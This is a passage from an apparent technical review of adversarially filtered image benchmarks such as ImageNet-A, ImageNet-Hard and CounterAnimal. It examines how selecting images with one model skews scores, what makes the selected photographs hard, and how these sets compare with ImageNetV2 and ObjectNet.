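| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% | 17.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 17.7 |

Compared with training on all of ImageNet, training on the filtered set lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points for these ResNets and by 21 to 26 for the two EfficientNets, which belong to the filter's own family. But the ResNets also lost more when the training set shrank at random, and the last column removes that effect. EfficientNet-B0 falls between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 in accuracy after training on the random 40%, and it lost about one point more from filtering than those two ResNets did.

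This is close to the penalty of one or two points that AlexNet's results suggest for ResNets on ImageNet-A. But it is only one comparison, and chance in training could produce a one-point difference. EfficientNet-B7 remained the most accurate network on the images its features had helped to select, just as BERT remained the best model on HellaSwag.

### ImageNet-Hard and the failures of CLIP

CLIP scores 71% on ImageNet-A, while the original ResNet-50 scores 0.2%. For ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues filtered with CLIP ViT-L/14 instead. They gave CLIP 324 versions of each picture, made from 36 sizes and nine positions, and kept the picture only if CLIP got all 324 wrong. The pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The researchers also added validation images with six artificial corruptions, such as fog and frost.

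The filter left 13,925 images, and people then checked the labels. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 images that were obviously unusable, such as an all-black picture labelled as a great white shark. The first author flagged another 3,133 as doubtful. Three students examined all of these, 38 others examined 50 each, and their votes removed 2,280. Dropping near-duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" left 10,980 images. Even so, Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would score only about 85%. By comparison, Li and colleagues dropped 1.7% of the photographs in ImageNet-A.

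They published these scores in 2023:

| Model | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, the filter model | 1.86% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 2.02% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.60% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.93% |
| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-B7 at 600 pixels | 23.20% |
| EfficientNet-L2 at 800 pixels | 39.00% |

When CLIP does the filtering, ResNet-50 gets 14.7% of the images right and CLIP gets 1.9%. Each model does much worse than the other on the test made from its own failures, so we can't use either comparison to judge which is more robust. Still, the images CLIP gets wrong are also much harder for ResNet-50, which gets 76% of ordinary ImageNet images right.

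The OpenCLIP models help to separate the effect of sharing the filter's design from the effect of inheriting its weights. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and its ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as the filter and also learns from captions, but from different data. It scores almost 14 points higher than the filter. OpenAI also trained the filter's own network a little further on larger, 336-pixel images, and that version scores barely higher than the filter. Inheriting the filter's weights therefore lowers a model's score far more than sharing its design does.

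Filtering with a CLIP model may also lower the scores of other CLIP models. All 68 OpenCLIP models that Taesiri and colleagues tested scored below 16%, and even the largest did worse than ViT-B/32, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The cause could be errors that CLIP models share, rather than errors particular to the filter. ImageNet classifiers have learned how ImageNet's labellers use each class name, whereas CLIP models rely on the name alone. Where a name is ambiguous, all CLIP models might make the same error, and a CLIP filter would keep those images.

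The two networks with the best scores in the table take much larger input images than the rest, so their scores don't show that the EfficientNet design is best at handling images CLIP fails on. EfficientNet-L2 was also trained on a large collection of images outside ImageNet.

### CounterAnimal and the dispute over backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that tests like ImageNet-A make CLIP look more robust than it is because they target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, targets CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, removed the poor ones by hand and labelled the background of each remaining photograph. Then they measured the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned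 images, and kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which CLIP did best into an easy group and those with the background on which it did worst into a hard group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The filter model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. This filter selects whole groups of photographs, so the hard group still contains many that CLIP gets right. It is therefore much less strict than a filter that keeps only errors.

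| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, the filter model | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

The filter model has the largest gap. Regression toward the mean would produce some of this, because Wang and colleagues chose the best and worst backgrounds using that model's scores. CLIP models with the same design but different training data have gaps six to eight points smaller. Those smaller gaps are better estimates of how much harder the hard group is for a network of that kind.

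Wang and colleagues report that, after accounting for overall accuracy, the gap is smaller for classifiers trained on ImageNet than for CLIP models. They conclude that CLIP isn't always the more robust choice. ImageNet-A suggests the opposite, and both results favour the kind of model that wasn't used to select the images. This pattern fits a filter effect well, but it could also reflect a real difference between the two kinds of model, since CLIP and ImageNet classifiers learn from different pictures and may pick up different shortcuts.

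Researchers dispute whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds at all. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out and put them on plain grey. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared. It shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 for CLIP ViT-L/14, and from 17.0 to 15.2 for AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the animal's outline as an extra input and still sees the background. They conclude that the hard photographs are probably harder for other reasons as well.

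Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for backgrounds. They blocked CLIP ViT-B/16 from using one region of a picture at a time to see which regions its answer depended on. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The share of errors that came mainly from the background was similar, at 6.2% for the easy photographs and 7.3% for the hard ones. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

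The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. If CLIP gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores, an unusual background could change its answer even though the answer depends mostly on the animal. The grey background would remove that influence, but Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as a confusion between similar animals. Cropping to the animal also makes it larger, which may help more with the hard photographs. On either estimate, backgrounds explain less than half of the gap for these models. Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs by background, but those with the backgrounds on which CLIP did worst may also have shown smaller or partly hidden animals.

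### Detectors and models that answer questions

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extends the same idea from classification to object detection. Its dataset contains 7,934 unaltered images, with 9,943 labelled objects, that leading object detectors misclassify with high confidence. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and researchers score it by mean average precision, which rewards both finding objects and naming them correctly. EfficientDet-D7 scored 74.5% lower on this dataset than on COCO, the standard test. As with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, the size of the drop means little by itself, because people chose images on which strong detectors failed.

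The comparison across several detector designs is more informative. Detectors with better scores on COCO didn't necessarily do better on the new images, and Lau and colleagues take this as evidence that higher accuracy on ordinary images won't bring robustness. The experiments of Phang and colleagues suggest another possible reason: filtering can change how models rank even when their underlying abilities stay the same.

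NaturalBench, a 2024 test for models that answer questions about pictures, uses filtering to find pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP-like models mix up. Each question has a different answer for each photograph in the pair, so a model that ignores the picture and gives the same answer twice must get one wrong. Unlike Ovcharov's filter, this safeguard doesn't depend on how good the filter model was.

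### What could make filtered tests fairer

The most obvious remedy is to filter with several different models. Suppose a test set has five equal parts, each made up of images that a different model got wrong, and each of these models scores 30% on the other four parts. Each then scores 0% on its own part and 24% overall, compared with 30% for an equally good model that wasn't used as a filter. With a single filter, the scores would be 0% and 30%.

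Requiring all five models to fail on every image would be worse, because all five would score zero and mislabeled images, which pass every filter, would make up a larger share of the test. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filters but warn that this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels. For images with disputed labels, they propose collecting more votes and scoring models on how well they predict how those votes are split.

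The filters also have to be strong enough. Ovcharov recommends using models from several developers and accepting a smaller test, but most of the models in that study could use almost nothing in the options that Haiku 4.5 had left. Adding them to the filter would probably have removed little of what GPT-5.6 could still use.

Another remedy is to leave models similar to the filter out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model's own score to judge how hard a test is. Wang and colleagues went further when they studied what makes CLIP models more robust, and excluded every model that shared the filter's architecture or training data. Among the remaining models trained on LAION-2B, larger ones still tended to have smaller gaps, so the benefit of size doesn't depend on including models similar to the filter. The gap was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the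 largest model, although it rose slightly from ViT-H/14 to the larger ViT-G/14.

Deciding which models count as related to the filter is harder. We clearly can't use ImageNet-Hard to rank CLIP at 336 pixels, but OpenCLIP is a borderline case. For ImageNet-A, a strict rule would exclude every ResNet and therefore many of the experiments on training methods. Those experiments are still useful if they compare one ResNet-50 with another, since the penalty then applies to both, though perhaps less to the one whose training differs more from the filter's.

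Publishing the unfiltered pool would help most, because other researchers could then measure the filter's effect. Ovcharov released all 11,990 questions along with the filtered set, so readers can see that the filter lowered GPT-5.6's score by about nine points. ImageNet-Hard draws on public datasets, so anyone could repeat its selection with another model, although the manual checks would take work. If researchers had the pool behind ImageNet-A, which included 81,413 photographs of dragonflies alone, they could filter it with a vision transformer and see whether ResNets then scored higher than transformers.

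## What makes the selected photographs hard

ResNet-50 could have failed on the ImageNet-A photographs because they have features that make them hard for any classifier, such as tiny or half-hidden objects, or because of associations it learned from its training pictures. In the second case, a model trained on other pictures might classify the same photographs correctly.

### What the makers of ImageNet-A noticed

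Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of photographs that had passed the filter, and many of the networks' mistakes seemed to come from the background. ImageNet's labels apply to whole pictures, so a network can learn to associate a class with whatever usually surrounds the object. They saw that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails, and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

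In other mistakes, networks seemed to apply a class too broadly. They labelled bicycles and even circles as "tricycle", and thin lines spreading out from a point as "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Networks also seemed to rely too much on colour and texture, for example in pictures of dragonflies.

The errors on one swimming American alligator are harder to explain. The classifier labeled it a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. The scene presumably changed little between frames, so a single misleading cue can't account for all of these labels.

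These are impressions from looking at pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred, and they describe only failures. To show that feeders cause mistakes, we would also need to know how often feeders appear in photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, later tested the hummingbird example. They split the evidence that a ResNet-50 uses for each class into components, and a person checked which components responded to something other than the object. They found 322 such components in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For hummingbirds, one component responded to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

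Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, and found some that four different networks all classified as hummingbirds. The networks also classified some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. Since they kept only pictures on which the networks agreed, these examples show that the mistake happens but not how common it is. The four networks had different designs, which suggests that the cause lies in the training pictures.

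### Small objects in crowded scenes

Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet and noticed that ImageNet-A had smaller objects, more cluttered backgrounds, and less typical settings. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore or in the air.

Taesiri and colleagues measured clutter with a detector that recognizes 1,203 kinds of object. They found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

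Li and colleagues ran a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs and used Grad-CAM to draw heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to each answer. The network got 6% right. For about 70% of its wrong answers, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object. For example, it classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as a park bench with 73% confidence, and the heatmap highlighted the bridge.

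A heatmap can't show why the network was wrong. The network might have recognised the lynx if the bridge weren't there, or it might have been unable to recognise the lynx and based its answer on the bridge instead. Changing the picture is a better test because it shows whether the network then gets the answer right.

### Helping the network find the object

Li and colleagues first used the object detector Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes that may contain objects and then classifies the contents of each. They took the class of the box with the highest confidence score as the detector's prediction for the whole picture. Because detectors use larger inputs than ordinary classifiers, the researchers trained most of the classifiers further on larger pictures to make the comparison fair. All scores are for ImageNet-A.

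| Network | Classifier, 224×224 pixels | Classifier, larger input | Used in a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | – | 38.09% | 45.74% |

The larger input was 800×600 pixels for the first three networks and 600×600 for EfficientNet-B7. ResNeXt-101's score tripled with the detector, even though the input size was the same. But the detector was also trained on hand-drawn boxes around objects in ImageNet pictures, using only the 200 ImageNet-A classes, so some of the gain could come from this extra training.

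The EfficientNet-B7 result is easier to interpret because the network was unchanged. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train a detector around it, so they used another network to pick out 20 promising regions, had EfficientNet-B7 classify each one, and took its most confident answer. It gained 7.7 points just from looking at parts of the picture instead of the whole.

### Cropping by hand

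A detector can miss the object or choose the wrong one, so Li and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the 7,373 photographs that their volunteers had cropped by hand. The table's last column compares the gain with the gap between the original score and 90%, which is roughly what ordinary classifiers score on regular photographs from these classes. AdvProp is a training method that uses adversarially altered images as additional examples.

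| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 34% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 22% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 33% |

Cropping closes between about a fifth and a third of the gap for these networks. ResNet-50 starts at zero only because it was used to filter the photographs, so almost any change to them would raise its accuracy somewhat. But ResNeXt-101 wasn't used in the filtering and gained even more, so regression toward the mean can't be the main reason for the gains.

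Cropping removes the background and enlarges the object, since the crop fills the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave ResNet-50 each one at roughly the size the object had in the original picture. ResNet-50 scored 16.94%. They attribute the gain up to this score to removing the background, and the remaining 8.2 points to enlarging the object.

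The split is rough because many of these crops were 56 pixels wide or less, while ResNet-50 was trained on pictures 224 pixels wide. A network may do badly on such small inputs even when the object is easy to recognise, so the experiment could understate the effect of the background.

In 41% of the photographs, the object takes up at most a quarter of the picture's width and a quarter of its height, and so at most a sixteenth of its area. In another 29%, the object spans more than half the width or height. ResNet-50 classified only 11.9% of the photographs in this second group correctly after cropping, so something other than a large background must make most of them hard.

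### Masking the background automatically

A more recent experiment found almost no benefit from hiding the background on ImageNet-A. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a network to cover with noise the parts of a picture that a ResNet-18 doesn't need. Accuracy rose from 57.23% for a standard ResNet-18 to 59.97% with the mask on ordinary ImageNet pictures with swapped backgrounds, but only from 1.98% to 2.09% on ImageNet-A, a gain of about eight photographs, which is well within chance.

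This is consistent with the cropping results, because the masks leave the object at its original size and no person chooses what they cover. If a photograph shows a small pug next to a large kitchen appliance, the mask may keep the appliance and cover the pug. The masks also leave about half of the picture visible on average, and many objects in ImageNet-A are much smaller than that.

Mask quality can greatly affect accuracy. When Rubinstein and colleagues put cut-out objects on plain grey, accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures, was 68.0% with one method of finding the object and 57.7% with another. The most likely explanation for Formby and colleagues' result is that their masks often fail to isolate the right object in ImageNet-A, not that backgrounds are harmless.

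### Zooming in on the centre

Taesiri and colleagues found that a much simpler change recovers over half as much accuracy as hand cropping, without anyone having to mark where the object is. They enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% (0.21% in their results table) to 14.58%.

Zooming in on the centre works because the objects tend to be small but central. Taesiri and colleagues tested nine positions in each picture, at several sizes each. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was up to about 25 points lower away from the centre, compared with about 1 to 5 points lower on most of the other test sets. They warn that a model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

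The filter probably contributed to this. The ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph, but in the usual version of this technique all ten show the object at the same size. The filter would therefore remove a photograph if moving the frame helped, but not if only zooming in would have helped. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, and ObjectNet has nearly as strong a centre bias even though its images were not selected using a model.

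### The best of 36 framings

Taesiri and colleagues also tested how well each network could do with the best framing of each picture. They used the same 324 versions of each picture as for ImageNet-Hard, and counted a picture as correct if the network got any version right. They then repeated the test with the 36 most useful versions.

| Number of framings | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Naming a different class each time |
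|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 71.28% | 0.5% |
| 36 | 55.68% | 97.16% | 18% |
| 324 | 66.68% | 98.45% | 100% |

Thirty-six different guesses made at random from the 200 classes would include the right one 18% of the time. ResNet-50's 55.68% is far above that, so in many photographs it can recognise the object when it is given the right part at the right size.

The figure for 324 framings means little, because 324 guesses are more than enough to name all 200 classes. Even someone who guessed independently each time, often repeating a class, would include the right one in

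$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

of cases, which is more than ResNet-50 managed. ResNet-50 does worse than this because it tends to repeat the same few wrong answers.

ResNet-50 could not achieve either accuracy in use. If it answers "candle" for one framing and "jack-o'-lantern" for the other 35, only someone who already knows the picture shows a candle can pick the right framing. Taesiri and colleagues also chose the 36 framings by checking which ones led to correct answers, which further inflates the result.

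To get a realistic figure, they had each network classify many zoomed-in versions of each picture and give the answer it was most confident in. They chose the versions using ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the method didn't rely on ImageNet-A's labels. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 scored 16.11%, ViT-B/32 rose from 9.64% to 24.69%, and CLIP rose from 71.28% to 76.57%. The same method lowered all three networks' scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so zooming in helps with something particular to sets like ImageNet-A.

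A filter can use the correct labels, since filtering always compares a model's answers with them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used these 36 framings instead of ten crops, they would have removed more than half of the photographs now in ImageNet-A. Much of the set's difficulty for ResNet-50 therefore depends on how they framed the photographs during filtering.

### What remains when the object is in plain view

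Li and colleagues tested people on ImageNet-A-Plus, a cropped and refiltered set meant to rule out framing as an explanation. The researchers left enough background around each object that it filled about as much of the picture as objects of its class usually do in ImageNet.

| Who or what classified the pictures | ImageNet-A-Plus |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | 79.5% |
| Person 2 | 76.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 49.57% |
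| EfficientNet-B7 | 36.33% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 19.72% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 13.39% |

The networks classified the whole set, while the two people saw only a sample of it. The best network in the table was 27 points behind the less accurate person. Its mistakes can't all come from small objects or large backgrounds. Li and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 mistook a red fox for a flamingo, perhaps because of the fox's unusual pose, and a monarch butterfly under gauze for an apron.

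The two people often failed on different pictures. Li and colleagues' counts give an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.18 between them, compared with about 0.6 for a typical pair of ImageNet classifiers. Filtering out easy pictures lowers kappa, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, many of the human errors probably came from slips or unfamiliar classes rather than unrecognisable pictures.

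The networks in the table were trained only on ImageNet and date from 2021 or earlier. Li and colleagues didn't test CLIP, which scores 71% on the harder, uncropped photographs of ImageNet-A. The 27-point gap is therefore evidence only about ImageNet-trained networks of that period.

### How many of the labels are wrong

The best direct evidence on ImageNet-A's labels is still the 1.7% of photographs that Li and colleagues dropped. CLIP's results with 36 framings provide a rough check. For all but 2.84% of the photographs, its answer matched the label in at least one framing. If it also matched 18% of wrong labels at least once, as random guessing would, then at most about 3.5% of the labels could be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because a mislabelled photograph often shows something similar to its label, such as a damselfly labelled as a dragonfly.

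By many estimates, that would still make ImageNet-A's labels cleaner than ImageNet's. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives an estimate of about 20% for label errors in ImageNet's validation set, although estimates vary a lot with what counts as an error.

Pictures with several objects are a separate problem. Li and colleagues found that many photographs still contained objects from outside the 200 classes, and these objects may distract even a classifier that can answer only with the 200 classes.

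### How serious the mistakes are

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts classification errors by how excusable they are. It checks first for overlapping classes, then for confusions between similar things, then for answers that a related object in the picture might explain. It classes all remaining errors as severe failures. They ran it on 962 models, 801 of which scored below 30% on ImageNet-A.

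Overlapping classes explained less than 0.8% of the errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 8.5% on ImageNet. Confusions between similar animals or plants made up at most 47% of the errors on animal and plant classes, compared with up to 88% on ImageNet. Even for the best models, the program could explain at most half of the errors on ImageNet-A, and the rest were severe.

Models' mistakes on ImageNet-A look severe partly because Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that are hard to confuse, so few of the available wrong answers are close to the right one. A model would probably make milder-looking mistakes on the same photographs if it could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

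Peychev and colleagues attributed at most 6.2% of the errors on man-made objects in ImageNet-A to spurious correlations, compared with 15% on ImageNet. This is limited evidence that filtering removes spurious cues, because their program counts an error as a spurious correlation only if the wrong answer and the true class often appear together in ImageNet pictures. It would count "ski" as an answer for a ski mask, but not "hummingbird" for a bee on a feeder unless bees and hummingbirds often share a picture. It also leaves out errors caused by a missing cue, such as failing to recognise a cow because there is no grass.

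A comparison with human experts suggests that the program misses most errors caused by spurious correlations. The experts had attributed 52 of one model's ImageNet errors to this cause. The program put only 7 of those in the same category and classed 23 as severe failures with no explanation. Some of the unexplained errors on ImageNet-A are therefore probably due to spurious correlations too.

### Missing cues or misleading ones

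Hendrycks and colleagues argue that filtering removes examples that a model can solve with simple spurious cues, so models must learn more robust features to do well. But the filter removes only examples with cues that help ResNet-50, and photographs with misleading cues may make up much of the set.

Suppose the background helps the filter model in 80% of the photographs in a pool, makes no difference in 15% and misleads it in 5%. The error rates below are invented, but any similar numbers would give the same pattern.

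| Effect of the background | Share of the pool | Filter model's error rate | Share of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 80% | 2% | 26% |
| Makes no difference | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Misleads | 5% | 60% | 49% |

Filtering reduces the share of photographs with helpful backgrounds from 80% to 26%, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but it raises the share with misleading backgrounds from 5% to 49%. The filtered set therefore still contains many spurious cues, most of which suggest the wrong class.

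Taesiri and colleagues found that masking the background in ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.75% to 68.02%. When they masked the object instead, the model still got 6.18% right, about 60 times as many as random guessing would, so backgrounds in ordinary photographs evidently help. In ImageNet-A, cropping away the background raised the model's accuracy by about 17 points, even without enlarging the object. Masking and cropping are different operations, and cropping also removes clutter that has no particular association with any class. Still, these opposite effects are what one would expect if the filter had selected photographs with unhelpful surroundings.

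A test without cues and a test with misleading ones measure different abilities. A model needs to have learned what cows look like to recognise one against a blank wall. If the cow is in a scene full of things the model associates with camels, the model also has to give the cow more weight than the scene, so it could fail even if it has learned well what cows look like.

These abilities would be hard to separate using ImageNet-A alone. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) points out that datasets of this kind don't suit controlled studies of particular objects and backgrounds, because the objects and backgrounds aren't combined at random. Researchers can instead place the same object on many backgrounds, but artificial pictures have their own problems. For example, *Corner Cases* (2025) used software to remove objects from ImageNet pictures and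 fill in the holes, but the filled-in backgrounds still contained cues to the class.

Misleading cues also vary by model. A feeder misleads networks that learned from ImageNet, where feeders often appear with hummingbirds and have no class of their own. The larger ImageNet-21K has a class for bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues tested networks on pictures that contained only the misleading cue for a class. They measured how reliably each network gave photographs of the class itself a higher probability than these pictures, with 1 as a perfect score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K averaged 0.850 over 100 classes, and one first trained on ImageNet-21K averaged 0.917.

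Shared training pictures could therefore explain why ResNet-50's failures carry over to transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, and why pretraining on more varied pictures helps. CLIP's high score could also be partly due to its different training data. It learned from captioned web pictures, so it may not share ResNet-50's mistaken associations, but it can have others that filtering with ResNet-50 would not target.

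## How filtered sets compare with sets collected without a model

Models score low on ImageNet-A partly because of its pictures and partly because of how they were filtered. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet can help separate these two causes, because their makers didn't use a model to decide which photographs to keep. However, the way they did choose photographs also affects scores.

### ImageNetV2 and the votes of its annotators

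Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also included some of ImageNet's validation pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too.

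From this one pool, they built three test sets with ten pictures per class and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

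"ImageNetV2" usually means the first set. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, but average accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest than on the easiest. That gap is about as large as the spread in accuracy among all the tested convolutional networks that did better than AlexNet. A set's difficulty depends heavily on how many people had to agree that a picture showed the object, so ImageNetV2 is not a random sample of Flickr, let alone of the world.

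Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to chance variation in the votes. Suppose seven out of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from ImageNet, it has already passed an earlier round of voting, so it is probably easy to recognise and got fewer votes than it usually would. If it comes straight from Flickr, it is more likely to be a hard picture that got more votes than it usually would. Matching pictures by their votes therefore pairs easier ImageNet pictures with harder new ones, which is another case of regression toward the mean.

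Engstrom and colleagues showed every ImageNetV2 picture and a sample of ImageNet pictures to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2's had been slightly higher in the original vote. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite this result as a drop of less than 3.6%, but 3.6% is the estimate, not an upper limit. The true drop could still be lower, because some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and Engstrom and colleagues didn't correct for that.

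### ObjectNet and its random poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for *ObjectNet* instead of searching for existing ones. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a phone app randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The app displayed a box to show how to turn the object, but it showed no example pictures, which might have influenced the worker's choice of chair or teapot.

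For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 remained after a manual check. The images cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Six networks, from AlexNet to the best network of 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

The check wasn't completely independent of what models find easy. Barbu and colleagues removed the photographs that showed a picture of the object on a screen, about 23% of the total, because models recognise them very easily. But they removed them as a group, which is very different from deleting each photograph that one network gets right.

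ObjectNet isn't a random sample either. The objects had to be safe, easy to move and neither too large nor too small, and *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) lists similar limits as biases of the dataset. The random rotations also make unusual poses far more common than they are in real homes, where most chairs stand upright. Because its makers designed the poses, ObjectNet's average error doesn't measure how often a classifier would fail in an ordinary home.

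### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on new photographs too. A higher score on ObjectNet could therefore mean that a model copes better with unfamiliar pictures, or only that it is a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

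$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted test set. The function $\beta(x)$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues fit $\beta$ only on standard models, which used no training data beyond ImageNet-1K and no special robustness methods.

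For example, Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is roughly $1.11x - 20.2$, where $x$ is its accuracy on ImageNet in percent. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2. It scores 67.0%, which gives it an effective robustness of 0.3 points. Now suppose a new training method raises its scores to 80% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. The line now predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for 1.9 of the three points it gained on ImageNetV2.

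Taori and colleagues fit their lines on logit axes, which replace each accuracy $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These axes stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to about 67%. The choice of axes can matter for small differences. AlexNet scores 44.0% on ImageNetV2, 1.5 points above the straight line that Recht and colleagues fit, but Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness at −0.28.

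A model can also get a high effective robustness by becoming worse on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the new method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted test. On one test made from video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the original networks.

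### A straight line and a bent one

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. These included 78 standard models, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data.

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the unfiltered sets very well. The linear fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 means the line accounts for all the variation among the standard models. Most robustness methods left a model close to the line. Doing well on computer-generated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial perturbations the correlation was −0.05.

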